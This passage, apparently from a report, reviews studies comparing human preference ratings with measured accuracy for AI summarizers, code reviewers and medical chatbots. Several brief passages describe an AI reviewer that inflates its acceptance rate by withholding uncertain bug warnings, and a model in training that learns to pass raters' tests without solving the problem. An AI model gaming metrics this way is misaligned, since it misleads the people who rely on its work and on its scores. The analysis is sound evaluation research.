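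Mistakes by the AI judges could produce the same pattern. One false alarm in a faithful ten-sentence summary cuts the lowest sentence score from 1 to 0, but the average only to 0.9. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a judge would have to err for such mistakes to explain the result, and then had an annotator label 492 sentences. All five judges erred less often than the calculated rate. But the calculation assumes that a judge's mistakes are independent, and one misreading of a document may well cause errors on several sentences.

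A second test checked directly for errors in summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. For up to 25 of these summaries per dataset, an annotator compared the sentences flagged by all five judges with the source.

| Dataset | Share of passed summaries that all five judges flagged | Flagged sentences that the annotator confirmed as unfaithful |
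|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

If the reviewed sentences are typical, roughly 30% of the passed summaries in AggreFact-Other contain a real error, versus 1% or 2% in AggreFact-CNN. Some of the confirmed errors, especially in HaluEval, are menu text left over from news websites, which a person could reasonably ignore.

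The people who passed these summaries may have missed the errors rather than noticed and accepted them. Summaries in AggreFact-Other average just over two sentences, so one bad sentence is about half of the text. It seems unlikely that many people noticed a bad sentence and still considered the summary mostly right. Clearer instructions would help only if people had noticed the errors.

A single label per summary is a poor standard for judging automatic checkers. A checker that overlooks small errors may agree with such labels more often than a strict checker does, and so appear better. Labeling each sentence or claim solves this problem.

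Strict labels on whole summaries also penalize length. Suppose 5% of each assistant's sentences are unfaithful, at random. A three-sentence summary will have at least one unfaithful sentence 14% of the time, and a ten-sentence summary will have one 40% of the time. Researchers should therefore report the share of unfaithful sentences as well as the share of summaries that contain one.

### How well automatic checkers do

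Checking every sentence by hand is slow, so many researchers use automatic checkers, which are either small models trained for the task or general models instructed to do it. Bao and colleagues tested twelve checkers on FaithBench and measured their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unfaithful summaries a checker flags and the share of faithful ones it passes. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, and the checkers scored between 45% and 58%.

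These scores don't mean the checkers were useless in general, because Bao and colleagues picked articles whose summaries divided popular checkers, including several of those they tested. The task was also hard for people. Most of the eleven annotators were experts in this kind of error, yet when they first worked independently, their agreement on some batches was no better than chance. They agreed much more after discussing their differences.

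*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested newer checkers on FaithBench and three other datasets. The best balanced accuracy on each of the others was between 82.6% and 85.1%. On FaithBench it was 68.8%, even though the researchers had dropped the benign and disputed cases.

They then built FaithJudge, which shows an AI judge other summaries of the same article along with people's notes on the errors in them. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%. The judge flagged 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries and passed 176 of 203 faithful ones. Because the method needs articles whose summaries people have already annotated, it can compare new assistants on a fixed set of articles but can't check summaries of other documents.

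An imperfect checker may still be better than a quick human rating. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues used ratings by developers of summarization systems as the answer key for news summaries. The developers considered 9.6% of the summaries factually unacceptable. Crowdworkers found 17% of those summaries, and only 8% of the summaries they marked as unacceptable were on the developers' list, compared with about 9.6% if they had picked at random. GPT-4 found 71% of the summaries on the list, and 65% of those it marked were on it.

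Checkers also differ in strictness. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of short highlights from hotel descriptions and reviews, found that some AI judges consistently mark too many errors and others too few. A researcher should therefore use the same checker for both assistants, and have people recheck a sample from each in case the checker is more lenient towards one assistant's style. The same caution applies to using a checker in training, as *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) does with clinical summarizers.

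### Whether the two rankings differ

Several recent studies have compared summarizers on both human preference and accuracy. In most, the same summarizer came first on both, but in some hospital studies people did not prefer the more accurate summaries.

The largest comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), covers novels, scientific papers, news, recorded talks and European law. It compares human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 1,820 items, three annotators ranked the six summaries and rated each for faithfulness, informativeness, coherence and conciseness.

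Raters preferred the human summary to each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons and rated the human summaries as more faithful. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher on coherence but still ranked below the human summaries overall.

The same people gave both sets of ratings, so their overall impression may have influenced their faithfulness scores. But Liu and colleagues also ran four automatic fact-checking methods, which used web pages and the source as evidence, and all four scored the human summaries higher on average. The methods relied on GPT-5.4, one of the systems being compared, so a bias towards its own writing can't explain the result. The raters were also unusually careful, since only 167 of 787 applicants had passed a test of agreement with experts. Ordinary users might give more weight to coherence.

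When the researchers removed the web evidence, the order changed only for news stories about scientific papers. Human summaries then scored 0.689 for factual support, below all five models, which scored between 0.724 and 0.752. Science writers often add background that the paper leaves out, and a check against the paper alone counts it as unsupported. With web evidence, the human summaries were ahead again. The models' instructions for this set had invited explanations of technical terms, so it would be unreasonable to penalize the human writers for including them.

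Two clinical studies also found broad agreement. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), evaluators most often preferred summaries written by experts (26 of 50 choices). These also scored highest for correctness, with 9.14 out of 10, but Claude Sonnet scored 9.12, so correctness can hardly explain the preference. The experts had a larger lead in usefulness (8.14 to 7.34), though that could also be due to chance. Claude Sonnet lost the fewest points for made-up content, so a ranking based only on that would have put it first.

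Golchini and colleagues found that emergency physicians reviewing one-sentence summaries preferred GPT-4o's in 50 cases and another physician's in 38, with 11 ties. The reviewers also rated GPT-4o's summaries as more accurate, 4.18 to 3.40 out of 5. The difference in accuracy is clear, but the difference in preference could be due to chance. The comparison may also have favoured GPT-4o, because reviewers checked both summaries against the earlier notes that GPT-4o could draw on. The other physician had also met the patient and may have included correct details that weren't in those notes.

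*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compares AI and physician summaries of 100 hospital stays. Reviewers liked the two equally, although the AI's summaries averaged 2.9 errors and the physicians' 1.8. A typical error was about as harmful in both, but the AI made more of them, so its summaries scored higher for potential harm, at 0.84 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7. Both scores are low, and the reviewers may reasonably have decided that other qualities made up for the difference.

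How much people edit a draft is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025), ten resident physicians with limited time edited drafts by an AI and by physicians. They changed a smaller share of the AI's text, but senior physicians then flagged more inaccuracies in the summaries that began as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*.

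### A procedure for comparing two summarizers

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *UniSumEval*, provide a good model for scoring summaries. They calculate three separate scores:

- **Faithfulness:** sentences without a factual error ÷ all sentences in the summary.
- **Completeness:** key facts that the summary conveys ÷ all key facts in the source.
- **Conciseness:** sentences that convey a key fact ÷ all sentences in the summary.

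The library summary has a faithfulness of 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. If the key facts are the closure, the six weeks, the van and the problem with returns, its completeness is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%.

Omissions need their own score because the assistant that leaves out less may also add more. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), an AI judge compared two models' summaries of 200 hospital admissions. The judge had a clear preference on both omissions and additions for 135 admissions, and for 102 of those it preferred one model on omissions and the other on additions. The two models were nearly tied on overall quality, so a single score would have hidden the difference.

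Lee and colleagues made checking easier by highlighting the parts of the source most similar to each summary sentence and showing an AI checker's verdict. Annotators still agreed less about most long texts than about short ones. On meeting transcripts, they agreed more than experts in an earlier study had, but some may have just followed the AI's verdict. Jain and colleagues found that quotations helped some fact-checkers, but a full verdict misled them when it was wrong. It therefore seems safer to show only the highlighted passages.

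Lee and colleagues had AI models draft the list of key facts and people remove bad entries, so a fact the models overlooked could never count as an omission. It is better for a person to write the list from the source.

A researcher with two assistants to compare could proceed as follows:

1. Before seeing any summaries, a person who knows the subject reads each source and lists its key facts.
2. The researcher splits every summary into claims. "The library will close on 3 March for six months" contains two, and only the first is right.
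3. Two people check each claim against the source without knowing which assistant wrote it. They mark it as supported, distorted or unsupported, and note whether an unsupported claim is nevertheless true. A third person settles disagreements.
4. They count how many of the key facts each summary conveys, and report this figure separately from the errors.
5. A different group of raters, with the source open beside the two summaries, chooses the one they prefer. The researcher records whether they opened the source and how long they spent on it, since a rater who never looked at it can't have checked the claims.

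## Comparing assistants that review or write code

Programmers who want to change a shared program usually submit a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues comment on before it is merged into the main version. AI reviewers comment on pull requests too. People's responses are recorded, so a company can see what they thought of the AI's comments without surveying them. It can also see whether the merged code later caused problems.

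| Signal | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted comments | The author changed the code as the comment suggested | Authors skip some valid comments and act on trivial ones |
| Thumbs up | A reader liked the comment | Few readers vote |
| Replies | The author agreed or objected in writing | Many authors fix the code without replying |
| Known bugs caught | The comment names a bug in the answer key | The key covers only bugs that someone knew about |
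| Reverts | Someone later undid a merged change | People undo changes for other reasons too |
| Security flaws | The merged code has a weakness that attackers could use | A flaw can stay hidden for years |

Accepted comments, thumbs up and replies are forms of preference rating. The other three signals concern errors.

A code review tool at Meta shows why it helps to collect both ratings and error data. The tool, described in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026), summarizes the purpose of a change and scores how far the code strays from it. Engineers gave the summaries 101 thumbs up and 11 thumbs down. Some engineers could then use the tool to check their own changes and merge them without waiting for a colleague. Nobody traced a defect to these changes, but engineers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. The paper doesn't give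 the counts behind these percentages, so the difference could come from only a few reverts. It is still a reason to keep monitoring the tool, despite the high ratings for its summaries.

### A high acceptance rate with low recall

Suppose that 100 pull requests contain 40 bugs. Assistant P comments almost entirely on variable names and spacing, while Assistant Q looks for bugs and is often wrong. These numbers are invented:

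| | Assistant P | Assistant Q |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 50 | 80 |
| Comments accepted | 45 (90%) | 32 (40%) |
| Bugs reported (of 40) | 2 (5%) | 28 (70%) |

P's acceptance rate is more than twice Q's, but Q finds 14 times as many bugs.

P can also keep its acceptance rate high by leaving out uncertain comments. Suppose it finds a possible bug that has a 60% chance of being real. If authors fix every real bug, reporting this one changes P's expected acceptance from 45 out of 50 (90%) to 45.6 out of 51 (89.4%). Any comment that is less likely to be accepted than P's current average lowers its expected rate, even though most programmers would gladly read a warning with a 60% chance of being right.

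P leads in the number of accepted comments, 45 to 32, as well as in the percentage accepted, so the company would learn more by counting accepted comments by type. If authors accepted 26 of Q's bug reports and both of P's, Q would have led to 13 times as many bug fixes.

Real tools can have a profile like P's. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests, each of which had introduced a bug that someone later fixed. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known bugs, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. The best systems found about a third of the bugs.

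The 78.0% usefulness figure is probably too high, because the AI judges were instructed to dismiss a comment only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. The 8.1% detection figure covers only the one known bug in each pull request, so a correct report of any other bug counted as useful but not as a detection.

In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini found 33.0% and 33.7% of known bugs after revising their own reviews, but the share of comments that were useful was 17 percentage points higher for GPT-5.2. A team would have good reason to prefer GPT-5.2, since it would find about as many bugs and leave fewer unhelpful comments to read.

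### What accepted comments measure

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of accepted comments. It covers more than 500,000 pull requests from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An AI judge matched each tool's suggestions to what the developers did next. Precision here is the share of a tool's suggestions that developers acted on, and recall is the share of the developers' fixes that the tool had suggested. Neither score drops when a tool misses a bug that the developers also missed.

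More than half of the pull requests had no human activity after the AI's review. The researchers left these out because silence could mean either that the comments were useless or that nobody read them.

They then compared these scores with an answer key of 136 problems that experts had identified in 50 pull requests. For the 11 tools with both kinds of score, the two precision rankings had a correlation of 0.69, with a wide 95% interval (0.12 to 0.94) because there were so few tools. In a separate check, experts judged 150 comments without seeing how developers had responded, and the tools whose comments they found more accurate also tended to have higher acceptance. So acceptance gives some information about whether a tool's comments are correct.

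What developers choose to fix is a poor guide to which tool is the better reviewer overall. Zhang and colleagues compared a ranking based on developers' fixes with one based on problems listed by experts. When they combined precision and recall into an F1 score, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.05, or practically none. Developers fix what matters to them at the time, while the experts listed everything they could find. Even within the developer data, the order depends on the measure. Greptile came second for precision but missed the top five for recall, and CodeRabbit came first for recall but missed the top five for precision. Martian, the company behind the benchmark, funded the work, and two of the co-authors work for firms whose tools it ranks, including Greptile.

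Acceptance rates can also make a tool look less accurate than it is. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had replied to. Developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. But many of the rejected comments were correct. For example, when CodeRabbit recommended adding error handling to a new function, the developer replied that the code was a prototype and was meant to have none. By the developers' own account, only about 24% of all the comments raised a problem that didn't exist. They rejected the other comments because they preferred the code as it was, had already dealt with the issue or thought it belonged in another pull request.

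An AI model sorted most of these replies into categories, after its labels agreed well with hand labels on a sample. The larger uncertainty is that developers answered fewer than one in ten of the 332,693 comments CodeRabbit had written on these projects. Developers who disagree with a comment have more reason to reply than those who agree, who can simply fix the code, so the 36.4% may well be too low.

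Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, avoided this problem by checking the code itself. When a comment proposed specific replacement code, they counted the suggestion as adopted if the merged version had moved closer to it. Developers adopted 56.5% of the 25,673 suggestions made by people and 16.6% of the 88,011 made by AI reviewers.

Part of this gap must reflect the quality of the suggestions. In a sample of 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted, 28.7% were wrong. In another 24.0%, the AI had found a real problem, but the developer fixed it in a different way, so the suggestion counted as not adopted. If that share held for all the unadopted suggestions, the AI reviewers would have prompted a fix about 37% of the time instead of 17%. Human reviewers also have an advantage unrelated to accuracy, because a colleague can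 often refuse to approve a change until its author responds, while the author can usually ignore a bot without consequence.

Developers in these projects didn't favour safe comments as much as in the invented example. Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 16.7% of the AI's suggestions about defects and 16.8% of those about improving code that already worked. In their replies to CodeRabbit, developers accepted 36.5% of comments on how the program behaves and 35.8% of those on how easy it is to maintain.

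Yet developers rejected CodeRabbit's comments on behaviour and on maintenance for different reasons. They rejected 35.1% of the comments on behaviour as invalid, compared with 25.1% of those on maintenance. Preferring their own approach was a more common reason for rejecting comments on maintenance. An acceptance rate alone would make the two kinds look equally accurate.

### What AI reviewers comment on

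Developers at Meta seem to have had little patience for safe comments. Maddila and colleagues sorted three sets of comments into six themes: 2,000 by human reviewers, 2,000 by the company's AI reviewer, and 712 AI comments that engineers had liked, replied to and acted on.

| Theme | Human comments | All AI comments | Accepted AI comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and reliability | 44.4% | 25.5% | 46.1% |
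| Code quality | 19.2% | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| Security | 19.1% | 2.0% | 20.1% |
| Best practices | 7.2% | 30.8% | 3.5% |
| Performance | 6.6% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Code design | 3.6% | 16.2% | 3.3% |

The AI commented far more on best practices than people did and far less on security. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the human sample included only comments that led to a change in the code, while the AI sample also included comments that engineers ignored. Any human remarks about style that nobody acted on would be missing from the human sample.

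The table shows that the successful AI comments covered much the same themes as the successful human ones. The paper also concludes that engineers act on AI comments about correctness, security and code quality at rates comparable to those for human comments. The data can't establish this, because the human sample contains only successful comments and so provides no acceptance rate for comparison.

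The table also gives a rough estimate of which kinds of AI comments were accepted. Correctness made up 25.5% of all AI comments and 46.1% of the accepted ones, a 1.8-fold increase, while the share of best practices fell to about a ninth of its original size. If both samples came from the same stream of comments, a comment about correctness was about 16 times as likely to be accepted as one about best practices. The same calculation makes security comments almost 90 times as likely, which is hard to believe, so the samples probably differ in other ways. It is still clear enough that correctness comments were accepted more often than best-practice comments, and an assistant like P would have had a poor acceptance rate at Meta.

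Developers elsewhere have similar complaints. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026. These are the shares who ran into each problem with AI review at least half the time:

| Problem | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The AI missed important issues | 54% |
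| Its comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| They worried that relying on it made their own review insufficient | 46% |
| It nitpicked | 42% |
| Its comments were inaccurate | 35% |

Even so, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said it had made them worse. Both results can hold because a tool that misses important issues half the time can still catch some that a tired colleague would have missed. But the 78% figure reflects developers' impressions, and they can't notice bugs that both they and the AI overlooked. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond.

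### Human concerns as an answer key

If acceptance is an unreliable measure, a researcher could instead count how many of the human reviewers' concerns an AI reviewer also raises. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) applies this measure to agent instruction files, text files such as AGENTS.md that tell a coding agent how to behave in a project. Review is the only safeguard for these files because no test can check whether an instruction is true or necessary.

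People and AI reviewers both commented on 139 pull requests that contained an instruction file written with AI. In 109 of them (78%), a person raised a substantive concern that the AI had missed. People more often noticed that something was missing or untrue, while the AI reviewers concentrated on formatting and broken references.

This figure comes from ordinary working reviews, where people can read the AI's comments before adding their own. Someone who sees that the AI has pointed out a broken link has no reason to mention it again, so the human comments will tend to be about problems the AI missed. The paper gives no figure for the reverse case, in which the AI raised a valid concern that every person had missed, and that figure might also be high.

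Yang and colleagues then gave three AI agents the same pull requests and the full project, and counted how many of 1,912 concerns from human reviewers the agents also raised. A match counted only if two people agreed that the agent had raised the same concern, with a quotation to support it. OpenCode raised 3.9% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together they raised 6.9%.

These scores are very low, and the missed concerns weren't trivial. Where the outcome was known, authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed and 55% of those that at least one agent raised. Authors may have acted partly because they needed a colleague's approval, but that applies to both groups of concerns.

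Still, it is debatable whether an agent that misses a concern raised by a human has made an error. Some of the concerns are matters of judgement, such as whether a project should have a particular rule at all. One maintainer objected that a file did nothing useful and just listed dependencies, but another might have wanted the list. The researchers checked the concerns and removed 25 out of 1,987 as mistaken. The rest are reasonable, but a good reviewer might not raise all of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the agents got no credit for valid concerns outside this set.

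An answer key can also go out of date. In one reported example of an AI inventing facts, a person had confirmed that Java 21 was the current long-term support version, but two of the agents insisted it was Java 25. Java 25 became a long-term support version in September 2025, so the agents' answer may have been correct by the time of the test, though it was wrong when the person did the original review.

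Other studies that use people's answers as the answer key have the same difficulty. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns human reviewers' concerns into tests and checks whether an AI reviewer's comments help a coding agent pass them. The AI tools passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the tests, while human reviewers scored 100%, which was almost guaranteed because the tests came from their comments. Two annotators read 92 of the tools' comments and found them useful, so many were presumably sound points that the human reviewers hadn't made.

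Even an answer key that experts write specifically for a test can miss problems. Across the 50 pull requests in *CodeReviewBench*, there were 41 concerns that at least three tools raised but the experts' list didn't include. The list also had 6 problems that no tool found. The 41 concerns may not all be real problems, because AI tools can make the same mistake.

A fairer answer key could be made by pooling the concerns raised by people and by all the AI reviewers, removing the names, and having experts decide which concerns are valid. Each reviewer, human or AI, would then get a recall score against the same list. This takes more work, but it would let researchers measure how often people miss what an AI catches, which they can't do with any of these human keys.

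### Early studies of code that assistants write

Two early studies found that people often missed the errors in what coding assistants wrote. Both tested models that are now far out of date.

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions with human answers from Stack Overflow. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and judged 77% too wordy. In a small user study, participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, mainly because it was thorough and well written. They overlooked the false information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

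Participants in this study preferred the human answers most of the time, so preference and accuracy ranked the two sources in the same order. The two measures disagreed on individual answers, where good writing hid mistakes. People sometimes misdescribe the study as showing that programmers preferred the wrong answers.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people programming tasks that involved security, such as encrypting a message. Some could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and wrote their requests more carefully produced fewer security flaws. If a company had asked these programmers how well the assistant worked, the people with the weaker code would have given it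 good reports.

Developers can also misjudge how much time an assistant saves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomized experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards estimated that it had made them 20% faster. Newer assistants are much more capable and may well save time, but the experiment is still a good reason to measure the time rather than ask developers to estimate it.

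### When code passes the tests and reviewers reject it

Whether a program passes a test doesn't depend on how well anyone likes it. But a test checks only what its author thought of, and a reviewer may have good reasons to reject code that passes.

Suppose an assistant fixes the backwards comparison that made the web shop's program delete the wrong accounts, and tests confirm that the program now deletes only accounts unused for two years. But the assistant pasted in a second copy of the function that calculates an account's age instead of using the existing one. Someone could later change the two-year limit in the first copy and forget the second, so a maintainer would be right to refuse to merge the code even though it passes every test.

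Sometimes the code is wrong from the start and no test covers the fault. Newman and colleagues interviewed a developer who described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way people view their mail almost all of the time. The team noticed only after merging it. Other interviewees described changes that passed their tests but needed someone who knew the system to see what else they would affect.

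*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) measured how common this disagreement is. Maintainers of projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark reviewed changes that AI agents had written between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have refused to merge roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. This estimate allows for maintainers' inconsistency, as they would sometimes reject the human-written solution too. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, and others broke something that the tests didn't cover.

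The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. Many of the rejected changes might have needed only small repairs. The result therefore means that a test score is a poor estimate of how much code a team could use without further changes, not that the agents were half as useful as their test scores suggest.

Strict maintainers can also be wrong, and so can tests. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject correct solutions. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tests AI reviewers on believable but wrong changes. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, set to high effort, approved 28 of these changes, and in 16 of those reviews it had described the defect. It may have been too lenient, or it may have decided that the request never called for the behaviour that the tests checked. The study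 didn't sort the cases by explanation, so it is hard to tell whether the reviewer or the tests were wrong.

A researcher would count these reviews as 16 finds when scoring the comments, but as 16 misses when scoring the verdicts. The finds matter more if a team reads every comment, but only the verdict matters if the team merges whatever the reviewer approves.

A company comparing two coding assistants should run the tests and also ask maintainers whether they would merge the code, without telling them which assistant wrote it. The maintainers should give a reason for each refusal. If the reason is broken behaviour, someone can write a new test that shows the fault and run it on both assistants' code. If the code works but would be hard to maintain, the company should count the refusal separately, because no test is likely to catch the problem. If the maintainer just prefers another style,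 the company can decide how much that matters. The new tests should stay hidden from the assistants, since a model in training can learn to pass the tests its raters use without solving the problem.

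## Comparing assistants that give medical advice

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a sudden headache is dangerous usually cannot check the answer, and may not know which part of it to doubt.

Warmth also matters more in medicine than in code review. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, the AI researcher Nello Cristianini recalls that his father, a doctor, took calls at night from people frightened of dying who needed to hear from him. A reply that calms such a caller does some good even if it contains no medical facts. But a reply that calms someone having a heart attack could kill them, and that one mistake can outweigh hundreds of kind and accurate answers.

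### The 2023 comparison of physicians and ChatGPT

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions that verified physicians had answered on a Reddit medical forum and put them to ChatGPT. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Three health professionals compared each pair of answers without knowing which was ChatGPT's.

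Evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer to the physician's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated the quality of information as good or very good for 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers and 22.1% of the physicians'. They gave one of the top two grades for empathy to 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers and 4.6% of the physicians'.

The evaluators in this study rated empathy on its own scale but considered accuracy only as part of their judgements of quality and overall preference, and nobody separately checked the answers for invented facts. The researchers acknowledge this, and that the evaluators were coauthors of the paper.

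The published examples show how preference could diverge from the quality of the information. In one, a person who had hit their head on a metal bar asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed signs, such as vomiting and confusion, that would call for a trip to the emergency room. ChatGPT gave a similar list with more explanation and sympathy. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer, although on average they rated the physician's information slightly higher (4.67 out of 5, versus 4.33 for ChatGPT). For empathy, ChatGPT averaged 4.67 and the physician 2.33.

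Another person had swallowed a toothpick. The physician wrote that it had probably reached the intestines, while ChatGPT wrote that, without symptoms, it was "safe to assume" the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. James Davenport, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre, considers the physician's answer more accurate, but all three evaluators again preferred ChatGPT's.

ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. The preference for ChatGPT fell to 62.0% against the longest quarter of the physicians' answers. Length probably explains part of the preference, but some of the extra words were useful. When someone had splashed bleach in their eye, the physician advised flushing it and gave a poison control number. ChatGPT gave instructions for rinsing the eye for at least 15 minutes and described which symptoms needed urgent attention.

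Later studies of forum answers mostly found similar results. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with members of the public, who also rated the chatbot higher for empathy, quality and trust. They gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot answers that the researchers had attributed to a physician. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 answers well above replies tagged as coming from physicians on nearly every quality.

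In contrast, *Human vs. artificial intelligence* found that physicians outperformed ChatGPT when giving advice about drug treatment, even though their answers were shorter, with a median of 77 words compared with ChatGPT's 186. However, the evaluators recognized ChatGPT's answers in 209 of 210 judgements, so a dislike of AI could have lowered its scores.

### Trust in inaccurate answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice when medical advice is inaccurate. The journal NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

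The researchers collected 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, giving 3 points for "yes", 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "no". Answers with at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high accuracy (56%) and the rest as low accuracy (44%). The researchers then selected 30 AI answers of each kind and 30 doctors' answers.

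Three online experiments had 100 participants each. Every participant read ten questions, each with one answer. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time for all three kinds of answer, about the rate expected by chance, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

In the second experiment, participants rated the answers without knowing their source. The ratings below, except for validity, are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

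| | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Willingness to follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Likelihood of seeking medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The low-accuracy answers scored about as well as the doctors' answers. The differences in willingness to follow the advice among all three kinds of answers were small enough to be due to chance.

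High-accuracy answers scored better than low-accuracy ones on the first four measures, so the ratings provided some information about accuracy, but very little. Suppose 10% of one assistant's answers are low accuracy and 30% of another's are. At the rates in the table, people would judge 94.2% of the first assistant's answers valid and 92.6% of the second's. The second assistant would have three times as many low-accuracy answers but score only 1.6 percentage points lower, a difference that a slightly friendlier style could easily make up.

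An answer labeled "low accuracy" isn't always wrong. One "yes" and three "maybes" gave an answer 9 points, which put it in this group, so the 87% isn't a false approval rate. The physicians who sorted the answers also knew that an AI had written them. Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy when six other physicians judged the AI's and doctors' answers without knowing the source. Three of the original physicians, who knew the source, rated the AI's answers much lower. The two groups may have differed in strictness, but the original answer key could have understated the accuracy of the AI's answers.

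The doctors' answers weren't a demanding standard either. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that doctors write on such sites voluntarily and may not aim for their best work. Participants found these answers harder to understand than the AI's. Length can't explain the ratings, because all three kinds of answers averaged between 40 and 47 words. The participants were only imagining themselves as patients, and real patients might read more carefully or know more about their condition.

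### Good answers and poor decisions

An accurate answer helps a patient only if it leads to a good decision. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 1,298 people in the UK received descriptions of medical problems that could arise at home. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used one AI model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a web search. Doctors had written the answer key.

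Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who used the models, and named a relevant condition more often.

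| | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model named one in conversation | Relevant conditions participants listed, average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Much of the loss happened because users gave the models too little information. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and only 7 of those 16 users added more later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care.

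Participants also had trouble picking out the relevant conditions from the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is barely better than choosing at random.

The models' ranking changed between stages. Llama 3 did best when tested alone, Command R+ named a relevant condition most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users listed the most relevant conditions on average. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but a company choosing an assistant for patients can't assume that the one that gives the best answers will lead patients to the best decisions.

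Simulated patients were a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with another AI model, the model named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, and its results for each description didn't predict how people did with the same description.

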